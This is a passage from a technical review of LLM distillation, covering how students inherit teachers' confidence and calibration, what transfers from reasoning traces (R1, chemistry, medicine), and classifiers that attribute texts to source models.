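Gao points out that writing text with these probabilities is equivalent to picking a value of h at random, weighted by how likely the model thinks each value is, and then continuing as if the model had observed it. Suppose the teacher knows the year of a treaty and simply states it, while the student gives 1648 a probability of 0.4, 1659 a probability of 0.3 and 1713 a probability of 0.3. (These numbers are also invented.) To imitate the teacher as well as possible, the student should write "The treaty was signed in" and then pick one of the three years in those proportions. It should not write "probably", since the teacher never did. If the correct year is 1648, the student will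 be wrong 60% of the time in a sentence that sounds certain. Gao was most worried that nothing in the output marks the year as a guess.

The gap can also be in skill. In another of Gao's examples, a model is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates and can use a calculator for a small penalty. It will use the calculator too rarely, even though it has all the information the person had. If the model knows more than the expert it imitates, it makes the opposite error and asks questions it can already answer.

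In a larger example, again with invented numbers, the teacher has the knowledge to answer 90 of 100 questions. It answers those without hedging and hedges on the other 10. The student has the knowledge to answer 60 of those 90 and none of the other 10. If it copies the teacher's pattern question by question, it also gives 90 unhedged answers, but it lacks the knowledge for 30 of them. A reader who had learned from the teacher that unhedged answers are always right would now be wrong a third of the time.

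| | Asserts and knows | Asserts without knowing | Hedges but knows | Hedges without knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Student that copies each hedge | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Student that copies only the rate of hedging | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 |
| Student that hedges by its own knowledge | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The example assumes that knowledge is all or nothing and that guesses are never right. If three of the 30 unsupported answers were right by luck, the student's flat assertions would be 70% accurate instead of 67%. The example also assumes that the student hedges on exactly the same questions as the teacher. On questions it never saw in training, a student can at best hedge on the sort of topic that made the teacher hedge. In the worst case, it learns only that one answer in ten should contain a hedge and places the hedges at random, as in the third row. It then makes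 36 unsupported assertions and hedges on six questions it could have answered, so it is both overconfident and underconfident, as Goldberg expected.

### Matching hedges to the student's own knowledge

The obvious fix is to rewrite the teacher's answers to fit what the student knows. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models estimate and express doubt, describes a method called R-tuning that does roughly this. The developer first asks the pretrained student each training question. If the student gets it right, the developer adds a phrase expressing certainty to the training answer, and if not, a phrase expressing doubt. The student then learns to sound sure where it was right before fine-tuning.

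Matching the labels to what the student knows takes some work, because the developer has to test the student on every question and redo the labels for each new student. ChatGPT answers downloaded from the web still have ChatGPT's hedges, which haven't been adjusted to the student's knowledge. Schulman noted the same difficulty with human-written data, since the writers can't see what a given model knows.

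Schulman's own remedy has two stages. Fine-tuning examples show the model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning then teaches it when to do so. Goldberg suggests a reward that is high for a correct answer, fairly low for abstaining and strongly negative for a wrong answer. Put in some numbers, say +1, 0 and −2, and let p be the model's chance of being right. Answering pays on average when

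p − 2(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above two thirds. A model that learns to maximise this reward has to keep track of its own chances, which the fine-tuning loss never asks it to do.

Much of today's reinforcement learning doesn't use such a reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a lucky guess the same reward as a correct answer the model was sure of, and gives abstaining the same reward as a mistake. When a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance.

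According to The Decoder, Schulman complained that OpenAI's reward model, trained on human preferences, could predict which of two answers a person would prefer but not how much better it was. He also said that people tend to approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right". Gao notes that developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from where it started, and that this penalty applies equally to useful corrections to the model's confidence and to other changes.

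### Three measures of confidence

So far "confidence" has mostly meant tone, the wording of an answer. A model can also state a probability, such as "I'm 85% sure", and it has token probabilities, which readers normally don't see. In the treaty example, the student gave 1648 a token probability of 0.4. If answers like this are right about 40% of the time, its token probabilities are well calibrated, even though its tone is badly overconfident. Someone who tested only its tone or only its token probabilities would misjudge the other.

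The Berkeley result is still the clearest measurement of how much of a stronger teacher's tone a student picks up. But it covers only how often answers sound authoritative, not whether those answers are more often right, so it isn't strictly a measure of calibration. Evidence from other settings suggests that wording is a poor guide to what a model knows. Ji and colleagues, cited by Xi and colleagues, found that the uncertainty a model expresses in words is only loosely tied to the uncertainty in the meaning of its answers.

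Training can also make a model's measures of confidence disagree. Xi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, a method that trains only the confidence score at the end of an answer. Around a fifth of the responses also gave a confidence figure in the reasoning beforehand. Training had corrected the final figure but left the earlier one unchanged, so the two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of those responses, compared with 0.5% for the original model.

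Researchers commonly measure the calibration of stated probabilities with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives 90% confidence for half of its answers and 60% of those are right, and gives 50% confidence for the other half and 50% of those are right, the ECE is half of 0.3, or 0.15.

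### Stated probabilities in self-distillation

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token. In its experiments, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt includes extra help, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. The student answers a question and states how confident it is. With the extra help, the teacher gives most of its probability to confidence figures close to 100%. Training moves the student towards those figures, even though it won't have that help when someone uses it.

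They support this with a theoretical argument. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and μ_T(x, z) the teacher's chance when it also has the help z. Since the student never sees z, no rule based on x alone can reproduce μ_T. The student becomes overconfident because developers select for useful help, which raises the average of μ_T above μ and gives the student a target that is too high. If the help were sometimes useful and sometimes misleading, the teacher's chances could average out to the student's own. Similarly, someone who copies the confidence of classmates taking an open-book exam will be too sure of their own answers when they take it without the book.

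The measurements support part of this. The table shows average stated confidence followed by accuracy, both in percent, for one of the two distillation methods Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Task | Before | After ordinary distillation | After distillation with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Science questions | 89.7 / 31.0 | 97.2 / 49.1 | 38.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tool use | 97.1 / 64.7 | 99.6 / 67.6 | 69.9 / 70.6 |
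| Olmo 3 7B | Science questions | 83.1 / 33.8 | 88.2 / 45.2 | 52.9 / 44.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Tool use | 91.1 / 54.4 | 98.1 / 67.6 | 89.1 / 72.1 |

Distillation raised confidence in every row, but it raised accuracy more, so the gap between the two shrank in all four rows. The gap also shrank in all four cases with the other method. These results don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that distillation made overconfidence worse. Qwen3-8B was 59 points too confident about science questions before this training and 48 points too confident afterwards. The models were already badly overconfident, and distillation pushed their confidence closer to the maximum.

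A model that claims near-certainty about everything also gives the reader no way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a correct answer got strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this rate fell from 40% before distillation to under 9% after. It also fell in one other case but rose in the remaining two, so the loss doesn't always occur.

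The last column of the table shows the results of a small change to the procedure. The student tries each training question several times, and its share of correct attempts replaces the confidence figure in the training text. The student still learns how to answer from the teacher, but its confidence is now based on its own results. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this closed the gap almost completely, with no loss of accuracy. On science questions it left the model 12 points underconfident, and Olmo 3 stayed 17 points overconfident on tool use.

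Xi and colleagues tested what happens when only the source of the confidence figure in the training text changes. They had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions, giving its reasoning and a confidence score from 1 to 100. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations just before it answers to estimate whether the answer will be right. The probe was far better calibrated than the model's stated scores. On one set of questions that the probe had not been trained on, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.014, against 0.529 for the stated scores.

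They then replaced the confidence scores in the model's answers with figures from different sources and fine-tuned the base version of the same model on each set. In one answer, the model had wrongly named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe gave that answer 66, so the training text kept York and changed only the score.

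| Source of the confidence figures in training | ECE on similar questions | ECE on other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| (Original model, before the experiment) | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| The original model's own scores | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Share of sampled answers that agree | 0.063 | 0.236 |
| Share of sampled answers that are correct | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Probe's score for the answer | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

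The students had nearly the same accuracy and differed mainly in their stated confidence. A student trained on the original scores inherited nearly all of the original's overconfidence, while a student trained on the probe's scores inherited most of the probe's calibration. On about 13% of questions, agreement among the sampled answers greatly understated the model's accuracy, and the student trained on agreement understated it too.

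Part of the improvement came from giving the confidence figure more weight in the loss. When every token has equal weight, a single number at the end of a long answer has little influence, just as one-off facts do. Without the extra weight, the ECE on other question sets was 0.129 instead of 0.113, so most of the gain came from the choice of confidence figures.

The share of correct answers estimated the model's accuracy on each training question better than the probe did, yet the student trained on it was less well calibrated. Xi and colleagues think this is because the probe's score depends only on the model's internal state, which the student can largely reproduce from the question. The share of correct answers also reflects things outside that state, which a student can only memorise question by question. If they are right, confidence follows the same rule as the "Overall" paragraph and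 the date of the bridge, that a student generalises what it can predict from the context.

The method cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from knowledge. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, every confidence estimate stayed high, including the one from the probe of its internal state.

In both studies, teacher and student are versions of the same model, so the student isn't missing facts that a larger teacher has. Neither study therefore tests the situation Schulman and Gao had in mind, but both show that a student readily learns whatever confidence figures its training text contains. A student would probably learn a stronger teacher's figures too, with worse results, because those figures would describe knowledge the student doesn't have.

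### Token probabilities

A student trained on a teacher's token probabilities can inherit overconfidence even if its training data contains no confident wording. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used a 7B Qwen model as the teacher for a small classifier with 86 million parameters. The student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to the five possible answers to each algebra problem. Brown and Russell measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its top answer, averaged over all the problems.

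| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe on the teacher's activations | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
| Student trained on the probe's probabilities | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The ordinary student was less confident than its teacher and less overconfident in absolute terms, but it was still badly overconfident, given that random guessing would score 20%. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with the probe's removed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy. But Brown and Russell trained the probe on the correct answers, so some of the improvement comes from that extra information and not from a better reading of the teacher. The result also covers only one benchmark and a student that picks options instead of writing text. A small average gap doesn't prove good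 calibration either, because errors can cancel out.

A student can become overconfident even when its teacher is well calibrated, if the training data leaves out part of the teacher's distribution. Suppose the teacher gives 1937 a probability of 0.6 and 1936 a probability of 0.4. A student trained on both numbers, or on a large sample of the teacher's answers, can learn the same probabilities. But a student trained only on the teacher's top choice (the top-1 token) gets 1937 every time, and the loss pushes the probability of 1937 towards 1. The student would end up 40 percentage points too confident. A developer who collects answers with the randomness turned down moves the student in this direction, perhaps without meaning to.

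A student can fail to copy its teacher faithfully even when it trains on the teacher's full next-token distribution. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students this way from teachers of many sizes, with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The better the teacher was, the further the student's distribution was from the teacher's. Past a certain point, a stronger teacher produced a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. If a student can't match a strong teacher's distribution, there is no particular reason to expect it to match the teacher's calibration.

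The student's calibration therefore gets worse than the teacher's if the student copies the certainty of a teacher that knows more, and it can get better if someone replaces the teacher's confidence figures before the student trains on them. The student can also become needlessly doubtful, as Qwen3-8B did on science questions.

### Students that act over many steps

Small differences in ability can add up in agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as search or a code editor. If a teacher gets each step right 95% of the time and a student 90%, then over ten steps the teacher finishes without a mistake about 60% of the time and the student about 35%. A student that had learned to state the teacher's 60% confidence would be overconfident by 25 points, although the two differ by only five points per step. These numbers are invented and treat the steps as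 independent, whereas Lin and colleagues found that an agent's errors tend to be linked in real runs.

Lin and colleagues call the underlying problem the calibration-transfer gap. A method for estimating the chance of success can be perfectly calibrated on the teacher's runs but miscalibrated on the student's. The student's mistakes lead it into situations that the teacher seldom met, so the estimate no longer rests on relevant experience. Even in familiar situations, the student may fail where the teacher would have recovered, which makes the estimate too optimistic. On-policy distillation might help, because the student trains on situations that its own actions led to, but Lin and colleagues found no test of this.

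Some recent work transfers a teacher's confidence to a student within a single answer, but none of the papers in the survey checked whether a distilled agent's confidence in finishing a whole task matched how often it finished. An agent's confidence may not be worth copying. When Lin and colleagues had a 32B Qwen model answer questions by searching through documents, its stated chance of success had a calibration error of 0.125, while an estimate based only on the number of steps taken so far had an error of 0.046.

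## What transfers when students copy reasoning traces

In 2023, student models trained mostly on chat answers, and they copied the tone of those answers far better than the knowledge behind them. Since early 2025, many have trained instead on reasoning traces, in which the teacher works through a problem at length before answering. These students get better at mathematics, code and logic, sometimes by a lot. They also pick up the teacher's reasoning style, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from that.

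### Gains from DeepSeek-R1's traces

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families that it had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the smaller models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same base models on six sets of reasoning problems. Each cell gives the ordinary model's accuracy and then the R1 student's, in percent.

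| Model | All six sets | Syllogisms | Everyday causal judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 69.3 → 77.7 | 50.0 → 81.2 | 31.9 → 47.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 81.3 → 89.2 | 84.4 → 100 | 53.5 → 52.8 |
| Llama 8B | 81.9 → 86.6 | 81.2 → 96.9 | 66.7 → 64.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 92.2 → 94.6 | 93.8 → 100 | 73.6 → 75.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 94.0 → 95.5 | 96.9 → 100 | 81.2 → 77.8 |
| Llama 70B | 95.3 → 96.4 | 96.9 → 100 | 81.9 → 85.4 |

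Every student model trained on R1's outputs improved on syllogisms, which a model can solve by writing out the steps. On everyday judgements about causes, which rest on common sense, three students improved and three got worse. There were only 32 syllogisms, so each one is worth about three percentage points, and the larger models had little room to improve on either task.

Harder problems leave more room for improvement. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on 17,000 of R1's traces. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from five problems to seventeen. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 44.6%. On programming problems, the student's score rose from 48.9% to 57.0%. The Berkeley team's broad imitation results show no comparable gains.

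The 2023 conclusion about knowledge has held up better. On MMLU, which depends more on what a model knows, the same training lowered the score from 74.1 to 73.0. Traces from QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, did raise it to 78.4, possibly because many MMLU questions also require some reasoning.

### What a trace adds to an answer

Suppose a training example is the problem 47 × 38. A student that sees only the answer, 1,786, has to produce the whole result at once, and it learns little about any other product. A trace might show that 47 × 40 is 1,880, that 47 × 2 is 94, and that 1,880 − 94 is 1,786. Each line is easy to predict from the earlier ones. The method of rounding up and subtracting the excess recurs with other numbers, so many examples push the student's weights in the same direction, as with the "Overall" paragraph. After training, the student writes its own intermediate results and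 predicts the next line from them.

Traces from R1 and QwQ also include failed attempts, backtracking and corrections, which polished solutions leave out. Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on about 4,600 traces from QwQ and, separately, on short worked solutions from a public dataset. Training on the traces raised the model's AIME score from 16.7% to 40.0%. Training on the short solutions lowered it from 16.7% to 13.3%, and lowered its score on an easier mathematics test from 84.8% to 70.4%.

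The two sets of solutions had different writers, which makes the comparison less clear. But in another run, the team kept only QwQ's final explained solutions and deleted the thinking before them. Training on these solutions lowered the student's average on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 49.5%, whereas training on the full traces raised it to 66.3%. Length could explain some of the difference, since the student trained on full traces wrote about 15,900 tokens per AIME problem, up from 825, and so could do far more computation on each one.

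Much of the ability seems to have been in the student already. Li and colleagues got similar gains when they updated fewer than 5% of the model's parameters. Hu, Lu and colleagues, in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, report notable gains from fewer than 920 examples. This interpretation resembles the view of fine-tuning that Schulman and the LIMA team took in 2023, except that here benchmark scores improved as well as ratings.

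### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

Li and colleagues then damaged the 4,600 QwQ traces in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. The table shows the average score over the four mathematics tests, and the last column shows how much of the 9.6-point gain from intact traces each version preserved.

| Training traces | Average score | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
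| None (original model) | 56.7 | – |
| Intact, with correct answers | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers only | 63.1 | 67% |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2 | 78% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | none |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 66% |
| One third of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 58% |
| Two thirds of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 5% |
| Two thirds of steps deleted | 53.5 | none |
| Two thirds of steps swapped for steps from other problems | 52.0 | none |

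Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The first claim is convincing. A student trained on traces full of errors like "1 + 1 = 3" kept most of the gain, while one trained on sound steps in the wrong order lost nearly all of it. But "minimal" is too strong, because a loss of three points is substantial when the whole gain is under ten, even if it is small relative to a score of 66. The results are also noisy. Removing 20% of the keywords hurt more than removing 50%, which makes little sense unless differences of three points can arise by chance.

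Words that signal reflection did little without the reasoning that normally accompanies them. When the team deleted two thirds of the steps, the student used words like "wait" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored lower. When the steps were shuffled, over 92% of responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The 2023 actor-critic answer had the same problem, with textbook contrasts instead of self-correction.

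Unaltered traces contain both the teacher's wording and its reasoning, so word counts alone can't separate their effects on the student. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a distilled student's word frequencies closely resembled R1's, especially for logical connectives and human-sounding interjections, and suggests that this imitation may transfer an effective way of reasoning. The keyword experiment makes it doubtful that the interjections themselves contribute much to the student's performance.

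Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style Over Substance* (not the 2023 study of the same name), come closer to crediting style. They built synthetic traces that reproduce the stylistic patterns of reasoning models, and students trained on these did about as well as students trained on real traces, even when some of the patterns led to wrong answers. However, their patterns cover the structure of a trace as well as its vocabulary. The order of steps isn't style in the sense of something that can vary while the content stays the same, since a proof with its steps shuffled is no longer a proof.

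### Restyled teacher traces

In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) made a teacher model write in ways that students learn badly from, with the aim of protecting commercial models from copying. The teacher was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. For each style, they collected 200 pairs of ordinary and restyled answers to the same problems and averaged the difference in the model's internal activations. They then added a scaled version of this average to the activations while the teacher wrote, which shifts its style without retraining it.

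The four styles were informal thinking aloud ("scratchpad"), dense technical prose ("jargon"), a detour into an irrelevant problem ("distractor"), and a wrong approach that is then corrected ("dead end"). Students trained on an even mix of the four lost roughly 6% to 12% of their accuracy on two mathematics tests, while the teacher's own accuracy hardly changed. Training on distractor alone lowered one small student's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 32%, even though the teacher was most accurate in that style.

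This is weaker evidence for style than it looks, because most of the styles also change the content of the traces. The distractor and dead-end styles add material, and a digression into another problem closely resembles the steps from other problems that eliminated the gain in Li and colleagues' experiments. Even the scratchpad style came with an instruction never to backtrack. The jargon style comes closest to changing only the wording. Students could learn from the traces again after a 14B model removed irrelevant sentences and rewrote the traces in a plain tone, but this changed both content and wording.

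An unfamiliar style may still hurt a student model's performance. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that small models can learn less mathematics from a stronger model's polished answers than from answers they generated themselves, and attributes this to a style that is harder for them to learn. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a model reasons poorly in a style it has never practised. It reports that Qwen models stopped writing mathematics in their usual notation after training on outputs from Llama 8B. If so, R1's students must have gained more from its reasoning steps than they lost by learning its style.

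### Backtracking in a chemistry model

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, October 2026) shows how completely a student's reasoning habits can change. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The teacher, Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3, wrote traces for 40,000 reactions. The researchers measured backtracking by counting phrases from a fixed list, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider".

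| Text | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 11.9 | 100% |
| Kimi K3's traces | 0.23 | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on them | 0.27 | 12.6% |

The student dropped a habit that had appeared in all its traces, and its writing matched its training text almost exactly. The habit's rate rose only to 0.33 over two later stages, in which the student trained on its own outputs without a teacher.

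The figure of 0.23 can't be treated as Kimi K3's natural rate, because the generation prompt may have affected it. The prompt asked for a concise trace of 150 to 300 words under fixed headings, and it included the correct product, which left little to reconsider. Aneesh and colleagues name both the requested format and the supplied answer as possible causes, but don't separate their effects. They trained the student on the text Kimi K3 returned, without its hidden reasoning. The student therefore inherited the style of those documents, which the prompt shaped at least as much as Kimi K3 did.

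The student's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0% after training on the teacher's traces, so the loss of backtracking did not stop it from learning chemistry. The loss may have made the student less able to check itself, however. When the researchers asked it to consider alternatives, it backtracked 2.4 times as often but was no more accurate. When they told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. The researchers measured backtracking by counting phrases of reconsideration, a rough measure that nobody had yet checked against human labels.

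### Better answers with worse steps in medicine

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, graded the reasoning steps as well as the final answers, whereas the chemistry researchers graded only the final product. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical exam solutions written by DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested it on 1,273 new questions. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote over 64 answers. Yet the share of steps containing a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher.

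Among steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis, the share with errors rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. These figures depend on the judgments of a language model, Kimi K2.6, which graded each step separately. It saw the question, the options and the correct answer, and had instructions to ignore tone and look only for factual errors. The figures exclude steps it marked as uncertain, about 9% of the total.

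A judge that has been shown the correct diagnosis may mark a step as wrong just for considering another, even though doctors are supposed to consider alternatives. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the grading on 500 questions without showing the judge the answer. Errors in diagnostic steps then rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the increase was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.071). The doubling found when the judge saw the answer is therefore not reliable evidence, and Jiang and colleagues don't base their main claim on it.

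The evidence for the overall increase is much stronger. Errors across all steps still rose from 28.8% to 46.2% when the judge did not have the answer key. A clinical expert who graded 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them also found an increase, from 27.4% to 40.7%, though this was only one expert and a small sample. The gap also remained when the team rewrote each model's steps in the other's style, so the judge was not just reacting to confident prose.

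A student model's answers can improve while its reasoning steps get worse, because a small shift in preference can change the majority vote on a multiple-choice question. Distillation changed the vote from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the right option had already been the original model's second choice. The student learned to prefer the right option more often, but it also learned to write like an expert, making claims about symptoms and mechanisms that scoring the answer does not check.

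The student hedged about as often as before, although its steps had become much less reliable, so the amount of hedging would not alert a reader to the additional errors. Within a trace, a hedged step was still more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

### Tracing sentences to the teacher or the student

These studies compare whole models. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, work at the level of single sentences. They have a distilled model answer a new question, then feed the answer to the teacher, to the student as it was before distillation, and to the distilled model itself. For a sentence of n tokens, a model's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities,

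p = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n),

which keeps long sentences from scoring low just for being long. The three scores determine the label:

- A shared sentence has similar scores from all three models.
- A teacher sentence scores clearly higher with the teacher than with the original student.
- A student sentence scores clearly higher with the original student than with the teacher.
- A boosted sentence has similar scores from the teacher and the original student, but a different and usually higher one from the distilled model.

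Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distilled model writes "Let me test small values first" and gives the sentence a score of 0.7. If the teacher gives it 0.6 and the original student gives it 0.2, it is a teacher sentence. If both give it 0.3, it is a boosted sentence, one the student could already have written but is now more likely to write.

In the distilled models that Liu and colleagues tested, teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up over 70% of sentences on average. Teacher sentences clustered near the start, where the model restates the problem and plans. So the teacher's manner carries over to questions the student never saw in training. In the two smaller models (7B and 8B parameters), correct answers contained more teacher sentences and wrong answers more boosted ones. This correlation could arise because easier questions draw out more teacher-like text. The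 labels also don't distinguish style from reasoning, since a stock phrase and a clever step can both be teacher sentences.

Liu and colleagues then took several responses by the same teacher to each question and trained students on the one with the most teacher sentences. This raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over picking at random, and beat a method that favours text to which the student already assigns high probability. That seems to conflict with the claim that unfamiliar style is what holds students back. But in one setting, picking the longest response brought 1.7 of the 2.5 points, so most of the benefit may have come from more steps rather than more distinctive ones.

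### Trace length as a test of mimicry

Hu and colleagues, whose accuracy figures opened this section, take the most pessimistic view of what students learn. Their title contrasts two Chinese idioms, one about a man who copies how people walk in another city and forgets his own way of walking, and the other about a student who surpasses the teacher. They argue, based on length, that the first idiom better describes student models.

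R1 tends to write longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve. The correlation between its trace length and human response time averaged 0.64 across tasks, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary models and 0.34 for the R1 students. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but distributed that length across problems differently from both R1 and people.

Hu and colleagues explain this with a "Linear Inflation Law", under which a student multiplies its old output length by about 2.44 however hard the problem is. This can't explain why the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34. They correlated the logarithm of length with the logarithm of response time, and multiplying every length by 2.44 adds a constant to its logarithm, which doesn't change the correlation. The students must have lengthened some answers by a larger factor than others. The figure of 2.44 comes from comparing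 tokens per correct answer across six pairs of models, which doesn't show how length changes on individual problems. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the student wrote four times as much on AIME problems as on an easier test, so its output length still varied with difficulty.

The fall in correlation may well be real. It shows that students copy the amount of reasoning better than the judgement about when to use it, much as the 2023 students copied the wording of refusals better than the judgement about when to refuse. It doesn't show that the reasoning was empty, because the same students gave more correct answers.

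### When ability follows form

Whether a student gains ability from copied traces depends first on the subjects those traces cover. Li and colleagues trained a student on R1 traces about mathematics and programming, and its score on multilingual school mathematics fell from 42.3% to 33.7%. The medical student of Jiang and colleagues kept its expert manner on a second medical exam that it had not trained for, but it was no more accurate than before (59.4%, against 59.6%), and errors in its steps rose from 32.2% to 49.5%.

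When answers can be checked, a developer can discard bad traces, although the experiment with wrong answers suggests that this matters less than one might expect. More usefully, the student can keep learning without the teacher. The small chemistry student went from 31.0% to 42.8% by training on its own outputs after a program had compared them with the recorded products. But checking answers catches bad steps only when they make the answer wrong. Among medical questions that the model got right both before and after distillation, step errors still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. In school mathematics, where one bad step usually makes the answer wrong, step errors rose from 6.7% to 11.3% in a similar audit.

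The student's starting point makes the largest difference. Aneesh and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model, on the same 40,000 chemistry traces, and its score rose from 26.3% to 79.0%, well above Kimi K3's 57.4%. On reactions that form a new ring containing atoms other than carbon, the 8B student scored zero after training on the teacher's traces, while the 27B student scored 42.7%. Some of the larger model's gain came from learning to finish its answers, since it had previously run out of space on more than half of the questions. Its lead over the teacher is also partly due to the dataset, which often omits a reagent. Kimi K3 tended to answer that no reaction would occur, while the students had learned from the recorded products that one would.

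A weak student can still gain a lot from reasoning traces if the task isn't too hard for it. Mistral-7B began at 48.6% on the medical exam, far below Qwen3-8B, and reached 67.6% after training on the teacher's traces, while its step errors fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues think Mistral-7B lacked basic competence at the task, which the traces supplied. Qwen3-8B already had that competence, and training made it sound more skilled at medicine than it was.

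## Classifiers that identify which model wrote a text

The researchers in the previous sections knew which teacher had written a student's training text and measured how much of its style carried over. A source classifier instead takes a text of unknown origin and picks the model most likely to have written it. These classifiers are nearly perfect when choosing among models whose text they were trained on, but much less reliable otherwise, which limits their use as evidence of distillation.

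### The classification task

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to several models and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the other 1,000. Because the prompts were the same, recognising a response's subject would help the classifier little, so its accuracy above chance measures how differently the models write.

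The classifier starts from LLM2vec, a language model that represents a text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Sun and colleagues added a final layer that turns the embedding into one score per candidate model, then trained the whole classifier on the labelled responses. The classifier predicts the candidate with the highest score.

The classifier correctly identified which of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) wrote a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The developers have since replaced all five models, so the result is better evidence about the method than about current models.

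Accuracy was similar, at 96.3%, for four small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, where guessing would score 25%. It was 87.3% for the base versions of the same four, so pretraining alone leaves models with recognisably different writing styles. The differences are not always large, and the classifier could tell the base versions of Llama and Qwen apart only 81.7% of the time.

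Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy was 59.8%. On the most similar pair, the 14B and 32B models, the classifier was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The differences seem to come from the models rather than the prompts or sampling settings. Classifiers trained on responses to one collection of prompts scored between 88% and 99% on responses to three others. When Sun and colleagues varied only how Llama picked its next token, from always taking the likeliest one to several kinds of random sampling, classifiers could tell any two settings apart at most 60% of the time.

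### Where the signal lies

To find out which features the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four instruction-tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Punctuation and markdown removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
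| The same, with words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| The same, with letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Markdown only, with no words | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| (Guessing) | 20 | 25 | 25 |

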